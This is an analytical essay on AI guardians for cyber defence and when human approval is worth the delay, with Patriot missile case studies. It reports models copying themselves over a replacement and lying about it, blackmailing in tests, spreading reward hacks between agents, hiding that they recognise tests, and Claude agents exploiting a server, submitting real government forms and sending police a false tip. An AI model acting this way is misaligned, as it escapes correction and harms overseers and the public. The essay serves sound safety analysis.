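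Without the report, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the checker blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, the same checking model allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins. The researchers also tested auto mode with its classifier running on another company's model. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and the classifier raised false alarms on 3.9% of the twins. These tasks are unusually hard for any checker that reads only text. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with their system, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step.

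Anthropic and OpenAI have also found that AI overseers work better when they have more information. Anthropic cut its classifier's miss rate on a set of invented attacks from 12% to 7%, mainly by telling the classifier more about the project, such as whether it was visible to outsiders. OpenAI's AI code reviewer caught more faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run the code.

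Better evidence did not make up for a weak overseer, however. When Wu and colleagues gave the report to a less capable model, false alarms fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model apparently interpreted the report as evidence of safety in cases where it indicated danger. So overseers can be somewhat weaker than the systems they check, but they still have to understand the evidence they are given.

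Trial runs are also limited to actions people can undo. The system can restore a deleted folder, but it can't recall a payment or an email to 10,000 customers, so it has to block such actions during the trial and judge them from the attempt. Some effects appear only after the trial ends. A repair to a program may pass every test today and fail next month on a kind of file nobody thought to try. Even the best agent in Team Atlanta's test wrote faulty repairs that passed every automatic check.

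Even a complete record of an action's effects doesn't show whether the user wanted them. If a user asks an agent to free up space on her laptop, a checker can list every file the agent would delete, including 4,000 old photographs. It can't tell from the list whether she has copies elsewhere or has forgotten the photographs are there. It could guess from her past behaviour, but asking her would be much more reliable and take only a few seconds.

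## Whether a guardian more capable than people can be trusted

People can later review the decisions of most AI overseers in use today. Geer predicted guardians that are more intelligent than their owners. If such a guardian disconnects a hospital ward's computers, the managers may be unable to tell, even a week later, whether it stopped an attack or made a mistake, so they would need some other reason to trust it.

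### LeCun's case for defensive AI

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who led AI research at Facebook (later Meta), is confident that people can build reliable guardians. He expects well-meaning people to build defensive AI that defeats whatever harmful AI appears, and he compares it to a police force with jurisdiction only over other AI systems.

LeCun first proposed building a narrow AI whose sole purpose would be to destroy a malevolent general one in a Facebook post, which he labelled as not really serious and which is reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016). He argued that, with equal computing power, the narrow AI would win because it would put everything into the fight, while its opponent would spend part of its effort on taking over the world. In a 2019 debate with other researchers, he argued seriously that specialised machines always beat general ones, so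 the defender would "win every time".

Chess supports the idea that a specialised guardian could defeat a more general intelligence, since a cheap chess program beats almost any person. But the program's opponent can only make chess moves. A harmful AI could switch from hacking to fraud or persuasion, and a guardian that had to cover all of those would no longer be specialised.

The need to divide effort can also favour the attacker, so the guardian's specialisation doesn't guarantee that it will win. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power, and the guardian spreads its units evenly over ten systems. An attacker that spends 80 units on other aims can still send 20 against one system, twice what the guardian has there. However, the guardian can copy one repair to all ten systems, and it can move its resources once it detects the attack.

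One of the two main objections to LeCun is that the guardian must keep its advantage. Large companies and governments have far more computing power than criminals, which supports his argument as long as criminals run the harmful AI. But if the harmful AI is a leading company's newest model, the guardian may well be an older and weaker one. The guardian also has to stay ahead through every new generation, and a single defeat could be permanent.

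The other objection is that the guardian itself must have reliable aims. Muehlhauser quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who warns that a system optimising some variables will often push the ones left out of its objective to extremes. A guardian scored only on break-ins could get a perfect score by disconnecting every computer. If its designers also score it on keeping computers running, it might stop staff from installing anything new. Designers who knew how to specify everything that matters could have built the other AI safely in the first place. That point is weaker when somebody builds a harmful AI on purpose, because careful people could still build a good guardian against it.

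LeCun replied in 2019 that societies have corrected bad aims for millennia through upbringing and law, and that machines will be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. He compared building AI without safeguards to building cars without brakes, and pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks once the bad effects became clear. Russell thought the Facebook example proved his point, since a company full of experts had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, added that as systems become more powerful, such mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react.

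The disagreement depends largely on whether people can recover from the first serious mistake. Facebook's software could not stop engineers from changing it. Correcting faults as they appear has worked well for cars and aircraft, and it would also work for a guardian that people can still switch off. In 2023 LeCun went further and said that nobody will deploy such AI if nobody finds a way to make it safe. Companies have since released agents that sometimes work around restrictions. If Christiano is right to fear a takeover within three years, people have little time left to learn from accidents.

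LeCun also suggested that AI could set the objectives of other AI, much as an image generator can learn from a second network trained to detect its fakes. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed judge ends up producing one kind of output that the judge accepts. If a company kept training its agents until the guardian stopped flagging them, the agents could learn which harmful actions the guardian fails to detect.

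### Why a guardian might resist being switched off

An older worry is that even a harmless goal can give a system reasons to do harmful things. In a 2008 paper, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that without special precautions a goal-driven system will resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and gather resources regardless of anyone's safety, because these actions help with almost any goal. *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015) lists his four basic drives. The right-hand column applies them to a guardian.

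| Drive | What a guardian might do |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Switch off services it considers unnecessary, though people depend on them |
| Avoiding loss of resources | Stop administrators from reducing its access |
| Acquiring resources | Take over more computers to watch for attacks |
| Increasing utility | Look for new ways to prevent attacks, including ones nobody authorised |

Russell gave a simple version of the argument in the 2019 debate. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person might switch it off on the way, and the robot can disable that person. Let $V$ be the value of finishing the job, $p$ the chance that someone switches the robot off first, and $K$ any penalty for interfering. A robot that simply maximises its expected reward will interfere when

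$$pV>K$$

With no penalty, it interferes however small $p$ is. It needs no hatred and no survival instinct.

LeCun's co-author Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, objected that attacking people is a poor strategy because they fight back, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore this could shield its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things people are trying to avoid. LeCun proposed putting safeguards in the objective, which here means making the penalty $K$ large. If the coffee is worth one point and $p$ is 1%, any penalty above 0.01 is enough. A guardian that expects to stop 5,000 attacks worth a point each would need a penalty above 50. Designers could set the penalty at a million, but it would still apply only to the kinds of interference they had thought to define. A guardian might avoid it by persuading the operator not to press the button.

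LeCun also pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to stay on. A guardian's job never ends, so it always has a reason to stay on. Attackers try to disable security software, so a good guardian has to resist some attempts to switch it off. An order sent from a stolen administrator's account may look identical to a real one. The more certain the guardian is that it should stay on, the more suspicious a genuine shutdown order will seem.

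A request for more resources would be equally hard to judge. A guardian may have good reasons for asking to read all staff email, because many attacks start there. Its owner might approve the request, but would be alarmed if a coffee robot made it.

Designers could restore LeCun's condition by giving the guardian a series of one-day jobs, each scored only on that day's results. The guardian would then gain nothing from surviving until the next day, but it would also have no incentive to prepare for an attack the following week.

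All this assumes a system that consistently tries to maximize its score and plans far ahead. LeCun gave the orangutan as a counterexample because it is intelligent but has little social life and, he argued, no drive to dominate. The example suggests that intelligence can exist without such a drive, but it does not suggest that companies' AI training methods will avoid producing one.

Experiments have found some of the behaviour Omohundro predicted. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio describes a test in which a model learned from its files that a new version would replace it. It copied itself over the new version, then told the tester it didn't know what had happened. In other tests, Anthropic's Claude resorted to blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company blames online text that portrays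 AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says newer models no longer behave this way.

Better training can remove the behaviour if models are imitating stories, but if they are working out that survival serves their goals, it could return as they become more capable. Tests may not show which explanation is right, because models can recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic said it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on blackmail and similar scenarios because the model remarked so often on being tested that the company did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

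### Bengio's guardian without goals

Bengio proposes to avoid the problem by building a guardian that doesn't pursue goals. His "Scientist AI" would form hypotheses about how the world works, give each a probability, and use them to answer questions. When an untrusted AI agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the agent could go ahead only if that chance was low enough.

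He argues that more capable agents will eventually overwhelm weak monitors, while a monitor that is itself a highly capable agent might deceive its owners. The monitor must not be deceptive, even if the agents it watches are, and it can predict that an action will hurt someone without wanting anything itself.

Getting honest predictions is harder, because today's language models learn to predict what people would write, and people sometimes lie. Bengio gives the example of a job applicant who says "I agree with you", perhaps only to get the job. The Scientist AI would record as true only that the applicant said this, then look for the most probable explanation. He compares current training to training an actor to imitate or please people, and his proposal to training a psychologist to understand them. He accepts that it is not obvious anyone can build such a system.

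A guardian of this kind could still act fast. People could choose a limit in advance, such as a 1% chance of serious harm, and an ordinary program could block any action above it without asking anyone. The delay would depend on how much computation each prediction took. If weighing many explanations was slow, a quicker model could approve the obviously harmless actions first, though it might let through some more harmful ones.

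Blocking is only part of protection, though. The Scientist AI could screen incoming traffic, but it couldn't veto the commands of an intruder already inside, because the intruder wouldn't submit them for approval. A person or another AI would have to find the intruder, write the repair and decide which computers to isolate. An ordinary AI agent could propose those steps and the Scientist AI could veto the dangerous ones, which might be nearly as fast as letting the agent act alone.

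A simple veto would also work badly in an emergency. Suppose disconnecting a hospital server has a 5% chance of seriously harming a patient, while leaving it connected during an attack has a 20% chance. A 1% limit would prohibit the disconnection and leave the patient at greater risk. The system would have to compare acting with doing nothing, and the rule for choosing between them would serve as a limited goal. That is much less worrying than a program making its own long-term plans, but people would still have to decide which harms count and how much. Bengio also warns that a system with no goals could still be dangerous in the hands of people who want power.

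### When two guardians miss the same threat

An owner who doesn't fully trust one guardian can add a second. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each misses a fraction $m$ of threats and their misses have correlation $r$, then

$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+r\,m(1-m)$$

Suppose two guardians each miss 10% of threats. Out of 1,000 threats, the first misses 100. If their errors are independent, the second catches 90 of those, and 10 (1% of all threats) get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches only 45, and 55 (5.5%) get past both.

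Adding more guardians of the same kind may hardly help. If 5% of threats fall into a blind spot that all of them share, a hundred guardians will still miss at least 5%. An attacker who discovers the blind spot can use it every time, so the miss rate could be much higher in practice than in varied tests.

AI models tend to share blind spots because companies build them in similar ways. The models learn from much of the same public text, use similar networks and go through similar further training. If a method of attack appears nowhere in that text, several models may be unprepared for it. Two security products with different brand names may even run on the same model.

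The UK AI Security Institute has warned that models from one family may have similar blind spots, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In a simulation that Exame describes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of violations by the older GPT-6 Astra when it saw only the older model's actions, but 51% when it could also read that model's reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference, and the number of cases is not public. The older model's justifications may have persuaded the newer one, a risk that Anthropic tries to avoid by hiding the agent's explanations from its own classifier.

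A guardian might also notice another model's misbehaviour and not report it. Anthropic has published case studies of models acting on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. The failures include mislabelling a transcript. If guardians failed to report what they noticed, a second one would add little protection, even if it noticed everything.

A worse guardian of a different kind can be more useful as a second guardian than a better one of the same kind. If the first guardian misses 10% of threats and the second misses 20%, but they fail independently, only 2% of threats get past both. The bank program in Geer's story stopped the cancellation of logins when too many were being cancelled. It could only count, but it was unlikely to make the same mistake as the program it watched.

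### Cheating that spreads between agents

Misses can also become correlated because AI systems influence each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by having its program return the wrong answer that the test required.

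The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each piece as accepted or rejected. The figures below are for GPT-5.6 Luna and come from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
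| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

Agents seem to have copied the cheat partly because they took its acceptance as permission. When the record also included an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But agents could also see in the record how to cheat, which would explain why so many copied a cheat they knew had been rejected. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats also cheated.

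Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds without warnings, but warnings from honest agents kept it at 12%. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Cheating also carried over to new tasks, though mainly within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

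Results varied greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The agents were also working as programmers, not guardians, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Nobody knows whether a guardian would relax its standards after seeing another guardian approve something harmful. If it did, two guardians that acted independently when tested separately would no longer do so once they shared a record.

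There is some evidence of copying outside such experiments. In 2026 OpenAI agents working on a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood Research quotes one agent as reasoning that the exploit was out of scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says the agents probably found each other's messages only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the messages changed their behaviour.

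Guardians could review each case separately before seeing one another's decisions. This would slow the sharing of news about attacks, which is one of security teams' best defences. The teams could share descriptions of attacks and withhold the other guardians' verdicts, but Vaid's results suggest that even a description of a cheat can encourage copying.

### What agents did with the authority they had

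Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) shows how agents can exceed their authority without any apparent wish for power. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases in detail.

| Task and limits | What the model did |
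|---|---|
| Use a university's public analysis tool | Met an error, found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands on it to finish the calculation |
| Fill in a practice copy of a government form | Submitted the real form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it |
| Fill in a form, but stop before the final submission | Submitted it several times, expecting another confirmation page |
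| Carry out example tasks on random web pages, without logging in or sharing personal information | Sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder |

Models also used access tokens they found on government websites to get data that normally costs money, and link shorteners to get around limits on Anthropic's tools. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website.

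Some of these actions broke explicit instructions, but the police tip did not, because the instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude Haiku 4.5 was probably making up example content, not trying to deceive anyone. A person given the same task would know not to invent evidence in a murder case. An owner who gives an agent a list of prohibited actions has to rely on the agent's judgement for everything else.

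Claude sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay unacceptable, though they had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. More serious cases also went unnoticed for a long time. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its hacking tests, and it says the earliest incidents it found dated from April. It had told Claude that the tests were a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that one model attacked a real company's website in four runs. At OpenAI, two incidents took 10 and 22 days to discover, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

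Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had done minimal harm, but it cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. It also dropped some tests, moved others offline and began to repair or remove training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the US government said on the day of the report that it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties.

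After the earlier incidents, the company had also added another AI guardian. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. This is close to what Geer predicted, and it is an understandable step, since people had taken weeks or months to notice the incidents. The newer safeguards stopped every case in the October report when Anthropic tried them, but they may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before.

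Anthropic published individual incidents and not a rate, so these cases don't show how often agents exceed their authority. Many of the tasks were unclear or impossible, and the models looked for a way around the obstacle when they should have stopped. The same habit would be dangerous in a guardian, which might work around its owner's restrictions to keep intruders out.

### What a good record can show

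A long record without errors limits how often a guardian is likely to be wrong. If it makes $n$ independent decisions without an error, its true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

If a guardian makes 10,000 correct decisions in a row about suspicious email, its error rate is probably below 0.03%. Its owner can rely on that figure without knowing how the guardian reaches its decisions, as long as the email stays similar and people can tell afterwards which decisions were right.

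A guardian's record on email is weak evidence of how well it would decide whether to shut down a power grid. Decisions like that are too rare to build up a record of thousands, and people may never learn what would have happened if the guardian had chosen differently. Its errors might also not be independent, since a guardian with a hidden aim could decide correctly 10,000 times and wrongly on the one occasion when the aim mattered.

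Good test results are weaker evidence that a model can be trusted if the model can recognise the tests. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more often than researchers believe. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, however, models that often wrote about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so tests still help in choosing between models. However, this evidence comes from models whose behaviour in real use people can still assess.

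When a guardian's record is not enough, people can try to examine its reasoning, but they can't simply ask it for its reasons. In *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), Anthropic warns that a model's own explanations are not a reliable guide to its motives. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that monitoring is also getting more difficult.

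An engineer who can't follow the guardian's reasoning can still test its repair to a program by attacking the program again. But if the guardian reports that it must disconnect three cities now to stop a foreign power from disabling the grid tonight, the engineer has no similar way to test the claim.

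## When human permission is worth the delay

If an engineer can't check whether a guardian algorithm is right that three cities must be disconnected, the simplest safeguard is to require a person's approval before it acts. This protects the cities from a mistake, but it gives the attacker more time if the algorithm is right. Security teams face a smaller version of this choice whenever a program flags a server for disconnection.

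### A rule for a single alarm

Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $D$ the extra loss from waiting if it is, $C$ the cost of acting on a false alarm, and $q$ the chance that a person catches a false alarm. A program that acts alone makes mistakes costing $(1-p)C$ on average. If it waits for approval, the average loss is $pD$ from the delay plus $(1-p)(1-q)C$ from the false alarms that the person misses. Acting alone is therefore better when

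$$pD>(1-p)\,C\,q$$

Suppose a program disconnects a server when it detects an intruder, and 95% of its alarms are real. Suppose also that a human reviewer would catch half of the false alarms, but the ten-minute wait for review would let a real intruder do $100,000 more damage. Waiting then costs an average of $95,000 per alarm. If disconnecting a healthy server costs $500,000, the reviewer saves an average of $12,500 per alarm, and the program should act alone. If the server runs a payment network and disconnecting it costs $10 million, the reviewer saves an average of $250,000 and is worth waiting for.

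Solving for $p$ shows how reliable the alarms have to be before the program should act alone:

$$p>\frac{qC}{D+qC}$$

Waiting for permission costs as much as it saves when the program's accuracy is about 71% for the ordinary server and 98% for the payment server. If accuracy rose from 95% to 99%, waiting at the payment server would cost $99,000 per alarm and save only $50,000. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore make asking not worth the delay, even if attacks get no faster.

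A careless reviewer can also make the delay not worth its cost. At 95% accuracy, the payment server's reviewer has to catch at least 19% of false alarms to justify the wait. The testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Approving a coding agent's commands is a different job from judging intrusions, but a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of false alarms would save $68,000 per alarm, while the wait would cost $95,000.

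Reviewers usually catch more when they have more time, so the length of the wait matters too. The table uses invented catch rates for the payment server and assumes that a real intruder does another $10,000 in damage each minute.

| Time for review | False alarms caught | Average cost of waiting | Average saving | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10% | $9,500 | $50,000 | $40,500 |
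| 10 minutes | 50% | $95,000 | $250,000 | $155,000 |
| 30 minutes | 60% | $285,000 | $300,000 | $15,000 |

On these figures, a ten-minute review is much better than either a glance or a thorough investigation. If the alarm waits in a queue first, the delay grows without helping the reviewer catch more.

### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers sometimes reject real alarms. Suppose they reject a fraction $r$ of them, and an intruder whom nobody stops does $L$ more damage than one stopped at once. The average loss from asking about a real alarm is then $(1-r)D+rL$, instead of the $D$ lost when reviewers approve every real alarm. If $L$ is $2 million and the reviewer rejects one real alarm in 20, asking costs $185,250 per alarm, nearly twice as much as it would with no rejections. At one in ten, it costs $275,500, and removing the reviewer would reduce losses on the payment server.

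The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $10 million as equal to a certain loss of $100,000. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $10 million should ask for permission more often than the rule suggests. $C$ also depends on whose losses the company counts. A bank that wrongly disconnects its payment network loses some fees, while its customers may be unable to pay their rent. If the bank counts only its own losses, it will delegate too much. It would make a similar error if it counted only the damage to one computer when the same mistake would hit millions, as in the CrowdStrike outage.

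People may also want a human decision for reasons other than catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several jobs a person might do in an automated system. Besides correcting errors, a person can justify the decision, take responsibility for it, protect the dignity of those it affects, or deliberately slow the process down. A patient might reasonably want a doctor to approve switching off a life-support machine even if the doctor never disagrees with the software.

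Responsibility doesn't always require approving each action, though. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests treating people who use opaque autonomous systems as "handlers", like dog handlers. A handler answers for what the dog does without approving each movement. On this view, the manager who switched on the guardian and chose its limits would be responsible for its mistakes. That seems fairer than blaming an analyst who had four seconds to press a button, as long as the manager could have known what the guardian might do.

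### Why people miss false alarms

One reason for a low $q$ is that people defer to machines. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. In her account, the ship's automated system first identified the plane as an enemy and none of the crew was willing to challenge it. However, the US Navy's investigation found that crew members believed the airliner was descending when the ship's computers had correctly recorded it climbing, so the case is not clearly one of deference, and people can also misread a machine that is right.

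Deference also varies with what people know about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified objects, some with advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If that also holds for professional operators, which the experiment did not test, a short introductory course could make them worse reviewers than no course would.

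Boredom also causes reviewers to miss mistakes. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, an American general asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls it unrealistic to expect people to watch closely for long periods when nothing unusual happens. Long runs of success also lead them to skip checks. So the more accurate a guardian becomes, the fewer of its remaining mistakes its reviewer is likely to catch. A higher $p$ and a lower $q$ both weaken the case for asking permission.

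### The Patriot shootdowns

John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, on and off, for more than 35 years. Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire until an operator authorises it, which is close to having a human "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is close to having a human "on the loop". In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

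On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew shot the jet down, killing both airmen. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that British investigators suspected a power failure in the equipment meant to identify the Tornado as friendly. They also blamed Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the battery's communications equipment was still in transit. The Cove, an Australian Army site, describes the assessment that the crew, who could have overridden the classification, would have been more likely to do so with better information.

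Commanders then added a human check by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked the target. Soon afterwards, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile but hit a US Navy F-18 instead, killing its pilot. The officer either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure.

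An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. Instead of acting on such warnings, the Army reduced crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the official procedure.

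Patriot was nevertheless very accurate by one measure. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 flights by American and allied aircraft during the 30 days of the war. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, so two of Patriot's 11 engagements were mistakes. That is the 18% rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable, and it means $p$ in the rule was about 82%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, $p$ would have been 99.8%. How far an operator should trust an alarm therefore depends on how common attacks are as well as how good the system is.

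The Defense Science Board judged that a largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not skies crowded with friendly aircraft, and recommended more human control. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles and destroyed eight and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths. If an operator had had to approve each step, some missiles might well have got through.

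The response to the second shootdown shows the opposite danger. The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, prohibited them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule was never tested.

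Removing the automation would not eliminate such mistakes either. Kuwaiti forces accidentally shot down three American F-15s in March 2026. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports that most observers blamed a Patriot battery, but others blamed a fighter with a human pilot.

### How law misplaces people

Patriot already had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley says that nobody clearly defined this requirement and that it had little effect on how the Army built or used the system. Officials could claim to meet it if someone was sitting at the controls.

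Crootof, Kaminski and Price find the same habit across many areas of law. Lawmakers worry about something machines do badly, remember that people do it well, and add a person. *Humans in the Loop* calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers assume the combination will have the strengths of both, but it may have the weaknesses of both, or new ones. For example, the misunderstanding of the Patriot officer's order could not have happened in an entirely manual or entirely automatic system.

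The professors recommend that lawmakers first decide what the person is for, then regulate the whole system so that the person can do that job. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as successful examples of such regulation. For a reviewer of security alarms, this approach would mean rules about training, shift lengths, the information on the screen and the time allowed for each decision. Jones reaches a similar conclusion from five case studies, in which lawmakers who simply added a person to an automated process or removed one often harmed the value they wanted to protect.

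### Between prior approval and full autonomy

Owners of a guardian can often get most of the benefit of human judgement without delaying every action. The simplest method is to decide in advance what it may do without asking. A hospital could let its guardian disconnect any office laptop at any hour, but require a call to the duty manager before it acts on any device in a ward. The delay then applies only where $C$ is high.

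Such a rule works only if the guardian's classification is correct. A policy of letting Patriot fire freely at missiles but ask about aircraft would not have saved the Tornado or the F-18, because the system misidentified both as missiles. Authority can also remain in place after the situation it was meant for has changed. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly objects to hit and almost any risk seemed acceptable. The Army applied the same logic to lower, busier skies. An owner should therefore set an expiry date for each permission and renew it only after checking that the conditions still hold.

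A second method is to let the guardian take only actions that people can reverse, which lowers $C$. It could lock a suspicious file away for a week instead of erasing it, or suspend an employee's account instead of deleting it. This works only if somebody notices the mistake and the mistake hasn't disabled the means of reversing it. For example, many of the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed could not receive the correction.

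An owner can also give people time to veto an action. The guardian announces its plan and proceeds unless someone objects within, say, two minutes. If two minutes let an intruder do $20,000 more damage, the wait costs the payment server's owner $19,000 per alarm on average, and a reviewer who catches only one false alarm in ten saves $50,000. The main difference from prior approval is that the guardian acts if nobody answers. At 3 a.m., a guardian that needs approval may wait until people wake up, while one subject to a veto acts after two minutes. But if nobody is ever on duty at that hour, the delay only helps the intruder.

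Reviewing decisions afterwards adds no delay. It can't prevent the first mistake, but it can prevent later mistakes with the same cause, and it gives the owner a better estimate of $p$. It suits frequent, minor decisions, such as blocking email, much better than rare and drastic ones. Reviewers also need a sample of the alarms the guardian dismissed, because otherwise they will see its false alarms but none of its misses.

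*Assume autonomy*, a Computer Weekly opinion piece for security managers, recommends giving automated defences narrow authority at first and widening it as confidence in them grows, with quick ways to undo changes and clear reasons for each action. It also warns that an analyst who approves decisions without understanding them is a liability. It offers no data to support the approach, but the advice fits the Patriot record well, since Hawley also thinks crews should learn from experience when they can trust the system.

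### Keeping a manual fallback

All of these methods work better if people can manage for a while without the computers. A false alarm does much less harm in a hospital with printed medication charts and nurses who know how to use them than in one where nobody can find out which drug a patient needs. The charts also reduce the damage from a real attack and let the hospital switch off a guardian it no longer trusts.

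Geer's main recommendation in *A Rubicon* is an "accessible, continuously exercised analog option", meaning a way to do essential things without digital systems, used often enough to keep it working. He argues that a second copy of a program protects against a broken disk, but an attacker who can break one copy can break the other. A paper chart or a hand-operated valve does not share the program's flaws. He praised a 2017 Senate bill on running the most critical parts of the energy system by disconnected, analog means.

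He accepts that manual methods are often inefficient but considers the inefficiency a small sacrifice for resilience. Countries that built complete physical systems before the internet have already paid for them, and he thinks they could not afford to rebuild them after they decay. His example is cash. If shops stop accepting it, no one can buy food when the card network fails, and people who don't want their purchases tracked lose that choice.

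Skills decay along with equipment. Geer quotes the writer William Langewiesche, who studied the 2009 Air France crash and concluded that poor human performance leads to more automation, which makes human performance worse. *Aviation Week* magazine proposed requiring crews to fly a minimum number of take-offs and landings by hand every six months. A hospital could do the same by running one ward on paper for a morning each quarter. This would be a nuisance and might cause a few mistakes in a busy ward, but an untested fallback may fail when the hospital needs it.

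A manual fallback can't replace automation that works faster than people can. When the Air Force returned control of Patriot to human commanders, the commanders had no slower, manual way to stop a ballistic missile. Fallbacks are much more useful for keeping a hospital, bank or power station running after a defence has failed than for running the defence itself.

### What the public thinks of autonomous cyber defence

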